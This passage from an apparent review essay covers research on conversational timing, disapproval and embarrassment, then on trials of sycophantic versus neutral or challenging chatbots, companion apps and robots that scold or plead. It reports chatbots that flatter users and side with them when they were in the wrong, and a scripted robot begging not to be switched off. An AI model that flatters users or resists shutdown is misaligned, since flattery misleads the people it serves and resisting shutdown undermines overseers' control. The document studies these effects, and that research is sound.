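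The third experiment took place at a job fair, where 134 visitors talked over a video link. When a delay of 1.5 seconds set in, some of them saw an on-screen notice about connection problems, but they still felt less belonging. The notice may have kept the delay from weakening their sense of thinking alike, though that result was marginal. Already knowing the other person raised belonging by 1.57 points, about four times as much as the delay lowered it.

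A technical delay carries no information about the other person, yet participants felt its effect even when they had an explanation in front of them. A delay can therefore hurt even when it isn't a response to anything the person said or did. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use timing as an honest signal, because users may feel judged by a pause that has nothing to do with them.

Emma Templeton and her colleagues at Dartmouth College studied much shorter gaps. Sixty-six people each had ten conversations, and they felt more connected when replies came faster. People who already like each other may answer more quickly, so the team also edited recordings to shorten or lengthen the gaps. Listeners thought the speakers sounded more connected when the gaps were short. The clips were otherwise identical, according to Dartmouth's *When People ‘Click,’ They Respond Faster to Each Other* (2022),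 so the timing alone must have made the difference. But because the listeners were overhearing other people, this experiment can't show that a quick reply makes the speakers themselves feel closer.

### When silence is comfortable

A long gap between turns doesn't always make people feel less connected. For *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, Templeton's group recorded ten-minute conversations between 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of close friends. Participants then watched their own recording and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment. Strangers felt less connected as they went into a gap of more than two seconds, and they enjoyed the conversation less the more such gaps it had. Friends had more long gaps and felt more connected going into them. The drop in connection for strangers and the rise for friends both only just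 reached statistical significance. Three research assistants, who didn't know which clips showed friends, also found the strangers' gaps more awkward, especially the longer ones.

Strangers were more likely than friends to change the subject after a long gap, while friends more often laughed during it. A regulatory signal should produce adjustments like changing the subject. But the researchers measured the gaps without varying them, so having nothing left to say about a topic might have caused both the silence and the change. At the dinner, the friend's pause on its own would probably have meant little to someone who had known her for years. Her glance at the plate and the question about the holiday made its meaning clearer.

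Silences can last much longer than this. For *Expanded transition spaces*, Gardner and Mushin (2015) recorded five elderly women who speak Garrwa, an Aboriginal language, in two remote communities in Australia's Northern Territory. About half their silences lasted more than 0.9 seconds, and a few lasted more than ten. One woman asked a question, waited seven seconds, tried twice more and let it drop, with no sign that she minded. When another urged the others to hurry up so they could all leave, they agreed after pauses of 1.2 and 2.4 seconds but stayed where they were. Researchers who study English conversation usually treat a pause that long as a sign of trouble, such as reluctance or disagreement.

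Languages differ in how quickly speakers answer questions. Gardner and Mushin summarise a comparison of ten languages in which the average delay before answering a yes-or-no question ranged from under 0.1 seconds in Japanese to a little under 0.5 seconds in Danish. A half-second pause would therefore be normal in Danish but slow in Japanese. The average delay after questions in Garrwa was 0.75 seconds, but the methods were too different for a direct comparison.

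Still, Gardner and Mushin aren't confident that culture explains the long silences. The women had grown up together and had hours with little to do, and they answered instantly when the occasion called for it. Recordings of Anglo-Australian couples, at home in the evening or on a long drive, also contained silences of around four seconds. What a silence means seems to depend on the language, how well people know each other and whether anything else is going on. A listener who knows these things can allow for them. If a chatbot designer chose one length of pause to carry meaning for every user, it would offend some users and others wouldn't notice it.

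### Conversations that end at the wrong time

Research by Mastroianni and his colleagues suggests that people manage the endings of conversations badly, even though the clearest signal in the dinner story seems to be the friend saying she has an early shift and going home. Only about 2% of the 932 conversations in their two studies ended when both people wished. In the first study, 806 people answered an online survey about their most recent face-to-face conversation. Most were talking to someone familiar, and 88% had known the other person for at least a year, according to Loughborough University's introduction to a commentary by the conversation researcher Elizabeth Stokoe. In the second, 252 strangers talked in pairs in a laboratory for between one and 45 minutes.

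Only 30% of the conversations ended when at least one of the two people wanted them to, Scientific American reported. *Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor* (Schroeder, 2021) reports that 15.6% of individuals said the conversation had ended when they wanted it to. For the rest, the length they wanted differed from the actual length by nearly half, which for a 20-minute conversation would be almost ten minutes too many or too few. In the laboratory, about 69% of participants reached a point where they were ready to stop, according to the Harvard Gazette, but the average participant wanted almost a minute more. That average combines people who were eager to leave with people who would have gladly continued.

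Two people seldom want to talk for the same length of time, so even perfect signals couldn't let both stop when they want. They could let at least one person do so, but usually neither did. In *Do Conversations End When People Want Them To?*, Mastroianni attributes this to people guessing badly when the other person wants to leave, and describes endings as "coordination games in which both sides typically lose". This counts against the idea that humans signal their limits well. Listeners may hide their tiredness, or speakers may overlook it, and the studies can't separate the two.

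The finding is limited because the survey relied on memory, and its 806 respondents could only guess what their partners had wanted. Only the 126 laboratory conversations include both people's own answers. Schroeder also asks what it means to want a conversation to end. A moment of boredom can pass, and someone who leaves at the first wish to go may miss the best part. An article in The Conversation (2021) calls the 2% figure "a cause for celebration" in a sense, because in the other 98% of conversations people followed each other's cues until they could part without giving offence.

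Even on that kinder reading, if people stay on out of politeness, the speaker learns little from when they leave about when they had had enough. Their leaving does end the conversation, even if at the wrong time, and the woman goes home. A chatbot never ends the conversation for her, though she doesn't have to stay another ten minutes for its sake either.

### Disapproval that costs nothing

A friend who frowns may also stop calling, which makes it hard to tell whether the frown did anything by itself. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, separated the two with a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their own money to put into a shared project. Each group had four players, and each player received 20 tokens per round. Whatever they put in, the project paid every player 0.4 tokens for each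 token in the pot:

earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions of the group

Suppose three players put in 10 tokens each and the fourth, Daniel, puts in nothing. The pot holds 30 tokens and pays everyone 12. The contributors each end the round with 10 + 12 = 22 tokens, and Daniel ends with 20 + 12 = 32. If he had also put in 10, the pot would have paid everyone 16, and all four would have ended with 26. By putting in nothing, he gained 6 tokens and each of the others lost 4. If everyone reasons like Daniel, each player ends with 20 tokens, though they could each have had 32 by putting in everything. In experiments of this kind, contributions typically start at a moderate level and fall over the rounds.

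After ten ordinary rounds, the researchers let players see what the others had contributed and respond with points. In one version, the points were fines that reduced the recipient's earnings and also cost the sender money. In the other, the points only expressed disapproval. If the three contributors each sent Daniel the maximum of ten points in this version, he would learn how strongly they disapproved but still keep his 32 tokens.

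Contributions rose when such points became available, even though a player who cared only about money would ignore them. At first, the increase was about as large as with fines. But the effect of disapproval weakened over the ten rounds in which players could send points, and by the later rounds the groups with fines were contributing more.

This is the clearest evidence in the section that a signal can change what people do, even without facial expressions, but it doesn't establish why. Players may have felt ashamed, which would fit Leary's view that people keep track of how others value them. They may also have taken the points as a warning that the others would soon stop contributing, which would have cost them money. The fading fits either explanation, since people could get used to the shame or learn that the warning was empty. In either case, each player knew that the points came from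 people whose money was at stake, whereas a chatbot that objects to a user's conduct has lost nothing because of that conduct.

### Embarrassment and trust

Embarrassment differs from the other signals because the speaker shows it. Goffman thought that it reassures other people, and Feinberg, Willer and Keltner tested a version of this idea in *Flustered and Faithful* (2012). They filmed 60 students recalling embarrassing moments, and assistants rated how embarrassed each one looked. Each student also received ten raffle tickets to share with a partner as they liked. Those who looked more embarrassed tended to give more tickets away, so looking flustered was some indication of how generous a person was.

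Other people appear to rely on this. In another of the experiments, participants watched an actor learn that he had a perfect test score and react with either embarrassment or pride. They then played a game with him that measured trust, and they trusted him more if he had seemed embarrassed. Because the experiment compared embarrassment with pride, we can't tell whether embarrassment increased trust or pride reduced it. The actor's embarrassment was also mild and about a success, which is very different from the shame that makes some people avoid company altogether.

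### Short experiments and long habits

The close-call stories lasted about two minutes, Koudenburg's conversations five and Templeton's ten. Players in the public goods game had disapproval points for ten rounds of a single session. Most participants were students, and most were dealing with strangers. Outside the laboratory, their friends still winced, objected and had to go home. No participant spent months with a signal missing from a large share of their conversations, so the results can't show whether the effects would build up or wear off.

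In most of these designs, people expected the signal that was missing. The man who told the story about the falling tree had a listener looking at him, so he could expect a wince when the tree caught his foot. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening for a year doesn't expect one, so she may tell her story fluently to the end, with nothing to make her wonder how it sounds.

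## Trials of agreeable and challenging chatbots

Researchers can instruct a chatbot to agree or argue with people for weeks, while a person asked to listen badly in a laboratory can keep it up for only a few minutes. This lets them study habits as well as first impressions. Several teams have randomly assigned people an agreeable, neutral or critical assistant, and others have compared people who use a chatbot with people who don't.

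### Support that people expect from friends

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people and preregistered them, publishing their plans before collecting the data. They compared a sycophantic assistant, which actively affirmed the user's views and reasoning, with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The last two studies added a challenging assistant, which questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. All three assistants used the same release of GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone and style.

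The neutral version took the most work because training had already made the model tend to agree. The researchers passed each neutral reply through the model a second time to remove validating phrases. The neutral version was worth including because a trial that compares only a flattering chatbot with a critical one can't show whether the flattery or the criticism caused a difference in the results.

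In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated what kinds of support they would want from either someone close to them or an AI. They wanted much more understanding and care from a person (d = 0.77), and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). Their desire for practical advice did not differ significantly between the two. In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version of the chatbot. They rated the sycophantic version higher on understanding and care (d = 0.54) and on recognition (d = 0.73), the two kinds of support that people in the first study had wanted more from a person. They also rated it higher on how confident it left them about what to do next (d = 0.39), but not on practical advice.

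The third study measured how people felt about going to a friend after using the chatbot. Each of 592 people named a friend, relative or partner they would usually ask for advice, then discussed the matter with one of the two versions. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough (d = 0.26). On this evidence, the woman who lost the promotion might not tell her friend the story a fifth time, but she would then miss the remark about the other candidate's six extra years. The study ended before anyone spoke to the person they had named, so it can't show whether people talked to them less or found the conversation as hard as they had expected.

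### Three weeks with one assistant

The main study followed 1,364 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, for three weeks. Participants used the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version, or no AI. Those in the AI groups were asked to have twelve conversations of at least seven turns each about personal matters, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something questionable, because agreement could do the most harm there. The results therefore apply better to people seeking approval for a bad plan than to those who want help with tasks such as writing an email.

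| Measure | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group | Main outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning to the AI for advice as readily as to close friends and family | Higher, d = 0.19 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference, d = −0.08 | Yes |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference, d = 0.01 | Yes |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference, d = 0.06 | Yes |
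| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower, d = 0.20 | No |
| Time spent with others | No significant difference, d = −0.03 | No |

The sycophantic group put its satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, and the neutral group at 5.70. To see how large this difference is, imagine picking one person at random from each group. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the chance that the neutral user is the more satisfied of the two is

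Φ(d ÷ √2) = Φ(0.14) ≈ 56%

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Without any effect, the chance would be 50%. Nobody could spot such a difference in a single friend, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects can matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems.

The finding about satisfaction needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers had listed the measure in advance, but as exploratory rather than as a main outcome. Exploratory measures easily produce false positives. If a study had ten unrelated ones and no real effects, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The satisfaction result remained significant after a correction for comparing several groups (p = 0.022), but three of the four main outcomes showed no effect, including how well participants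 felt understood by other people.

It is also unclear which group changed. Participants without an AI completed only the first and last surveys, and the published comparison is between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Three weeks with a chatbot that had every kind word edited out might have made participants appreciate their friends more, so part of the gap may come from the neutral version.

The researchers favour the explanation that participants compared the chatbot with the people in their lives. In the neutral group, participants felt that these people understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction, while feeling understood by the chatbot didn't explain the drop by itself. This fits the earlier worry that the woman's friend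 would begin to seem slow or grudging next to a chatbot. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the size of the gap, so something else may have affected both the gap and satisfaction.

Other fears about agreeable chatbots found less support. People who used the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as those who used the neutral one, so agreement alone didn't displace human contact within three weeks. The effects also weren't concentrated among people with weak social networks, who might seem most vulnerable. Participants didn't think significantly better of themselves, either. They felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went by, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

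### An assistant that argues

The challenging version comes closest to restoring disapproval. People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood than those who used the challenging one, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards, were more inclined to act on the advice and were more certain of their own perspective. Emotional well-being didn't differ between the versions, so three weeks of being challenged doesn't seem to have harmed users' general mood.

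The sycophantic version may also have given worse advice than the other two. The researchers analysed the advice and found it less considerate of others and more focused on the user. They report no satisfaction score for the challenging group in the article itself, so it is unclear whether regular criticism from a machine makes people happier with their friends, perhaps by making the friends seem kind in comparison.

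In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabeled and in random order, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, while those who picked the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. People were about equally likely to name useful advice as their reason whichever version they chose. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so the study measures first impressions, and some people might change their minds after a month. Still, Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering users a choice of styles won't reduce sycophancy much.

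The sycophantic version agreed and the challenging version argued no matter what the user proposed, so neither gave contingent reactions. Users could still learn from the content of the objections, which addressed their reasoning, but not from the fact that the chatbot objected. To test contingent disapproval, researchers would need to have an assistant that approves of some plans and disapproves of others, and to know which plans deserve disapproval.

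### Who was in the wrong

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how a chatbot's agreement affects people who are in a quarrel. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. When asked for everyday advice, the models did so about 50% more often than people answering the same questions. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

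Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot.

People who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour. In the imagined dilemmas these differences were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for making amends. In messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75% in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the affirming condition. However,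 stating an intention or drafting a message is easier than apologising to someone directly.

In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its reply affected their judgement and intentions about as much as the supposed person's. Disapproval in the public goods game described earlier came from players with money at stake, but here a reply could influence people without the writer having lost anything, probably because it gave them something to think about. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In the other experiment with imagined dilemmas, a warm, human-like style made no detectable difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. A chatbot might therefore be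 able to tell people they were wrong in a friendly way and still influence them.

Participants nevertheless preferred to hear that they were right. They rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to return to the affirming chatbot. Some called it "objective" or "fair" although it had only repeated their own view.

### Why two studies of blame seem to disagree

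Ibrahim and colleagues ran an extra study to test whether users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives because it had turned them against the people they had quarrelled with. They had 1,099 people discuss a conflict once with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. The sycophantic version didn't lead people to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

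However, Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, while Ibrahim's team compared it with neutrality. If people rated how right they were at 5 after an affirming or neutral reply and 4 after a disapproving one, Cheng's comparison would show a one-point difference and Ibrahim's would show none. Some evidence fits this pattern. In the three-week trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their perspective than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral condition partly because participants often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

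The two teams also asked different questions, one about how right people felt and whether they would make amends, and the other about how much they blamed the other person. A man can become surer that he was right to miss his brother's wedding without blaming his brother more.

If the first explanation is correct, the effect that Cheng and colleagues found comes more from the disapproving chatbot than from the affirming one. People who start a conversation believing they are right would keep believing it unless someone objected, so an assistant that merely stopped flattering its users would do little to make them apologise. Researchers could test this by running all three versions in one experiment and asking both sets of questions.

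### Trials of using a chatbot at all

Other trials varied whether or how people used a chatbot, but not the opinions it expressed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type to the chatbot, speak to a version with a neutral voice, or speak to one with a more engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended.

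None of this made a significant difference to loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. An earlier version of the paper reported some small effects, which are still cited. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), for instance, reports that voice eases loneliness more than text at low and moderate levels of use. The revised result suggests that adding a voice, which conveys some of the tone that text leaves out, changes little if the chatbot remains agreeable.

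People in this trial could chat for longer than they had to. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the finding that heavier voluntary use went with more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Fang told AI Frontiers that it was unresolved whether heavy use causes loneliness or the reverse, and that future studies could benefit from a comparison group without AI.

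In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

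The trial was too small to rule out small effects. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it had only about a one in four chance of detecting a true difference of d = 0.20, the size Ibrahim and colleagues found for satisfaction. The trial does make a large effect of short daily chats unlikely, at least for people who hadn't sought out a companion themselves.

After one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to than the word-game players did (1.95 compared with 1.46 after the first week, on a five-point scale). This counts against the argument that AI companions dull the useful pain of loneliness, because the wish should have weakened if Replika had met their need for company. However, the difference had disappeared by the last day, and the questions didn't specify human company, so some people may have wanted more of the chatbot.

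Replika was also less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it for at least a few days, compared with 40 of the 65 players. Only six were still using Replika at the time of the survey, compared with 26 still playing the games. Word games are a demanding comparison, since many people play them every morning for years. Still, the result counts against the idea that everyone finds a tireless listener irresistible. People who seek a companion because they are lonely may respond differently.

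Participants who saw Replika as more human-like were also more likely to think it had affected their relationships, mostly for the better. This correlation is between two opinions held by the same people, and their scores on a separate social health scale showed no such link.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 Americans from using more than thirty AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. All of the participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also met people in person more often, and the difference in time spent socialising grew as the days passed. Working hours didn't change. Among the 442 people who answered two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still less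 lonely.

These participants had used AI mainly for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Yet when they lost access to it, about 8% of the two-week group wrote that they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. A larger share, 42%, noticed little or no change in their social lives.

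Participants knew they had given up AI, and people who agree to do so for money may expect to feel better and report that they do. The comparison group's one-day ban was meant to reduce this problem but can't remove it. Still, the trial is close to the test of displacement proposed earlier, and its result supports displacement. It doesn't contradict the finding that users of sycophantic and neutral assistants spent equal time with others, because both of those groups had an assistant to ask. An assistant may take the place of other people by being useful, whether or not it flatters the user.

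### Challenging what people believe about a breakup

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested an arguing chatbot that, unlike those described so far, was meant to make users feel better. The app, overit, holds a single conversation of about 20 minutes. The chatbot asks what happened, then looks for a belief that keeps the person unhappy, such as "I was abandoned because I am not enough". It goes through the evidence for and against that belief, suggests other explanations with "what if" questions, and finally asks what now seems different.

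A model instructed in one prompt both to comfort people and to challenge them tends to default to comforting them, so the team split the conversation into four phases and gave the model only the instructions for the current one. A separate call to the model checked the last few exchanges to see whether the user had voiced a limiting belief and whether the chatbot had challenged it. The conversation couldn't move beyond the second phase until the user had voiced such a belief.

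Of 254 adults, some had this conversation with the chatbot, overit, and the rest only filled in surveys. After a week, scores on a 16-item scale of breakup distress had fallen by 9.2 points among overit users and 3.7 points in the survey-only group (d = 0.70). After about a month, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points (d = 0.26). The gap had narrowed mostly because the survey-only group kept improving.

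The effect at one week is large for a 20-minute conversation, but the trial doesn't show that overit's challenges to participants caused it. The comparison group got no attention, so a chatbot that only sympathised might have done as well. A third of participants also didn't complete the one-week survey. A fair test would compare overit with an agreeable chatbot that asked the same opening questions.

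The chatbot also disputed beliefs that made people miserable, whereas the friend at dinner disputed a belief that protected the woman's pride. Someone who thinks she is worthless may be glad to hear a counterargument, but hearing that the other candidate deserved the job is much less pleasant. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot that delivered unwelcome verdicts got lower ratings for doing so.

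### Tiredness, awkwardness and closing time

In the trials that compared versions of an assistant, the researchers varied how it judged what users had done or thought, but not how patient it was. The chatbot was as ready to talk in the twelfth conversation as in the first, and because it kept no memory, it couldn't have recognised a repeated story. Participants chose from 16 topics, which gave them little reason to return to the same one. The trials therefore have little bearing on the woman's situation, where the problem is less any single reply than that she is telling the story for the fifth time. They also can't show whether she would stop sooner if the chatbot pointed out the repetition or gave her shorter answers.

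The trials also did not test awkwardness, since no group used a chatbot that hesitated after a boast, let a remark pass without comment or changed the subject. The MIT and OpenAI trial varied the chatbot's voice, but its engaging voice was designed to be pleasant, and uncomfortable pauses would have defeated that purpose.

Availability is harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues removed it completely, but they also removed the assistant's information and practical help, so nobody can tell which loss led people to turn to their friends. The overit chatbot ended every conversation itself, with a warm final message after at most 18 turns. Because everyone who used it got that ending, its effect can't be separated from that of the chatbot's other features. In the three-week trial, conversations stopped after at most 20 turns and participants followed the researchers' schedule, so they didn't have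 the unlimited access at two in the morning that worries critics.

A trial of availability alone would be simple to design. Researchers could give everyone the same assistant, close it at night for a randomly chosen half, and record whether those people slept, rang a friend or waited until morning to talk. It would be most informative with teenagers, because the theories' predictions are strongest for them. The MIT and OpenAI trial and the trials of the sycophantic assistant and the breakup chatbot all recruited only adults.

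## Experiments in which machines show displeasure, hurt or limits

Other researchers have made machines imitate the signals that those trials left out, programming robots to scold people or plead with them, and chatbots to hesitate or hold back their answers. One team recorded how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. Most of the robot experiments are older than today's language models, but they are still relevant to chatbots because many participants changed their behaviour even though they had little reason to think that the robot felt anything.

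### A robot cat that disapproves

*The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent* (Midden and Ham, 2014) reviews four experiments with a simulated washing machine. Participants chose settings such as temperature and spin speed, usually with instructions to get the laundry clean and save electricity. In earlier work, an energy meter on the control panel had cut consumption by 18%. In these experiments, the settings drew comments from an iCat, a Philips robot in the form of a stylised cat's head that could move its lips, eyes and eyebrows. It had six expressions of praise and six of criticism, such as "fantastic" and "awful".

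In the first experiment, 33 people programmed ten washes each. Those who heard from the cat used less energy than those who saw a meter, and Midden (2013), in *Persuasive Tech to Promote Sustainable Behavior*, puts the difference at 47%. With only about eleven people in each of the three groups, the true figure could be quite different. The cat also told people whether a setting was good or bad, while the meter only gave a number. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore gave some people the same verdicts without a face or a voice. A screen turned red while a buzzer sounded, more strongly the more energy they used, or turned green with a pleasant ring. People who heard from the cat still used less energy, so they apparently responded to the display of disapproval as well as to the information in it.

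The cat's criticism also seemed to work better than its praise, but regression to the mean may explain part of the difference. Midden and Ham scored each comment by comparing the setting that prompted it with the next one the person chose. Suppose a man ignores the cat and picks 30, 60 or 90 degrees at random every time. After a 90-degree wash, which earns criticism, his next choice will on average be 30 degrees cooler. After a 30-degree wash, which earns praise, it will on average be 30 degrees warmer. Criticism would therefore appear to work and praise to backfire. Regression to the mean can't explain why the cat did better than the coloured screen, because both reacted to the same kinds of settings.

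Two further experiments looked at when criticism helps. In one, 120 people did the same 16 washing tasks in different orders. Criticism had a larger advantage over praise when similar tasks followed one another, which let people apply what they had just learned. In the other, with 73 students, praise worked less well on those who had to clean their clothes and save energy than on those who only had to save energy. Criticism worked well on both groups. Midden and Ham suggest that praise for saving energy lets people turn their attention to the laundry.

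A washing machine has few settings, so someone who hears "awful" can easily guess what to change. If a chatbot said "awful" to the woman about her fifth account of the lost promotion, she wouldn't know whether it objected to her reasoning, her tone or the repetition. Midden and Ham accept that people may need more guidance in less orderly situations. Their participants had also taken on the goal of saving energy, whereas the woman hasn't asked for help to talk about the promotion less.

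### Orders, suggestions and slips

Criticism can provoke reactance, the urge to resist someone who seems to be restricting your freedom. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested this with a GPT-4o chatbot. They asked 158 people to imagine they were about to do something unwise or antisocial, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Participants told the chatbot their plan, and it replied in one of three styles. In the direct style, it told them what they should not do and what they should do instead. In the polite style, it suggested an alternative. In the third style, which the researchers call verbal leakage, it hesitated and seemed to let its disapproval slip out before correcting itself. For example, it called a new television "less necessary" and then took that back.

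Participants found the polite chatbot the most persuasive and the direct one the least. The polite chatbot also made them less angry than either of the others, and they felt it threatened their freedom less. In answers about how the reply had affected their plans, 33% of those about the polite chatbot expressed an intention to change, compared with 22% for the one with slips and 11% for the direct one. Some people became more attached to their plan when the chatbot gave them orders. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", but admitted that it was right.

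Many people found the polite replies bland, and one expected to forget the advice. Reactions to the slips were livelier but more divided. Some participants compared the chatbot to a sarcastic friend, and one said, "Even though it is a robot I don't want to disappoint it". Another felt so shamed by a remark about food that they thought they would probably not eat at all.

The experiment can't show that politeness alone made the difference. The direct replies gave orders without explanation, while some of the polite ones mentioned a benefit to health or the climate, so people may have been responding to the reasons. The plans were also imaginary, so nobody had to give anything up.

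The cat's criticism may have been better received because it judged a setting and left the next choice to the user. Earlier studies that Cox and colleagues cite don't settle whether having a face helps. In one, on diet, commands provoked more reactance when given as text than when given by a robot that used body language. In another, on saving energy, more human-like social cues increased reactance, particularly alongside controlling language. Rudeness can be useful when people want to be pushed. In a study of exercise robots, participants felt more competitive and worked harder with an impolite robot, and they sometimes found the polite one insincere.

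People also seem to accept bluntness when they have overstepped. In another study in the same review, people generally preferred a robot to refuse an inappropriate request directly and formally rather than indirectly or casually. People may therefore resist a chatbot less when it responds firmly to insults than when it is equally firm about an everyday matter such as dinner.

The slips are the closest any of these experiments came to imitating awkwardness. In an experiment with thousands of users of a voice agent, people engaged with the agent more and complied more often when it used filler words and interjections. Yet Cox and colleagues also cite research in which a robot's apparent slips provoked reactance when people saw them as manipulative. The chatbot in this experiment hesitated because it was instructed to, whereas a person who says "um" may really be struggling to find a tactful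 phrase.

### Pleas from machines

Machines can also imitate need, and robots can be made to plead aloud for mercy. The Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996, displayed a small creature that died if its owner neglected it. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, recalls that children and adults grew attached to the toy although they knew it wasn't alive.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant planned a week and played a question game with the robot, while an experimenter in another room secretly chose its lines. A voice from a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot begged them not to and said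 it was scared it would not "brighten up again". Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. People who switched off a pleading robot hesitated for 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for those whose robot had not pleaded.

People's reluctance to switch off the robot doesn't seem to have depended on friendship with it. Half the participants had met a chatty version, which joked about eating a pizza as big as itself, and the others a businesslike version that only recorded their answers. Chattiness made no significant difference to how many people left the robot on. Among those who switched off a pleading robot, people who had met the businesslike version hesitated for 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 for those who had met the chatty one. Perhaps they were more surprised to hear it beg.

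Some participants left the robot on because they felt sorry for it or thought that switching it off would go against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or worried about doing something wrong. Even someone who saw the robot as a mere appliance could have that worry, since a machine that warns it may not start again could be faulty. Participants also lost nothing by leaving it on. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* describes a 2007 experiment in which a scientist stood by and made people switch off a talking, cat-like robot that was begging for its life. They all eventually did, though not easily.

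A robot's protest can affect people even if the robot doesn't look human. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014), either a small humanoid robot or one without a human shape protested against an order, and the robot's appearance didn't significantly affect what people did. This fits the observation in *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) that people see robots as social beings even when nobody designed them to be sociable. The protest may not need to be spoken either. *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, 2015) investigated whether people had responded to the content of the protest or merely to hearing it spoken, and its subtitle reports evidence for "verbal, but not necessarily spoken protest". A chatbot's written objection could therefore have a similar effect.

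Feigned distress may also restrain people who mistreat machines. In Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, a researcher named Wieringa says that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot if it can pretend to suffer. The article also mentions a study in which people were less willing to hit a robot with a hammer after hearing a backstory about its personality and experiences. In these cases, a display of hurt makes people reconsider what they are doing, as a wince does in conversation. But people can't learn from a robot's scripted plea that they have caused pain, as they can from a person's wince, because nobody knows whether the robot can be hurt.

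### Limits without pretence

A machine can impose a limit without pretending to feel anything. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six versions of a GPT-4o chatbot, each of which added a different kind of friction to every exchange. Twenty-four people used all six versions, as well as an ordinary chatbot and a blank page, to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. After each paragraph, they rated the workload and how much the text felt like their own. They later solved 50 arithmetic problems to clear their short-term memory, then wrote down what they remembered of each paragraph and tried to tell one of their own sentences from three imitations.

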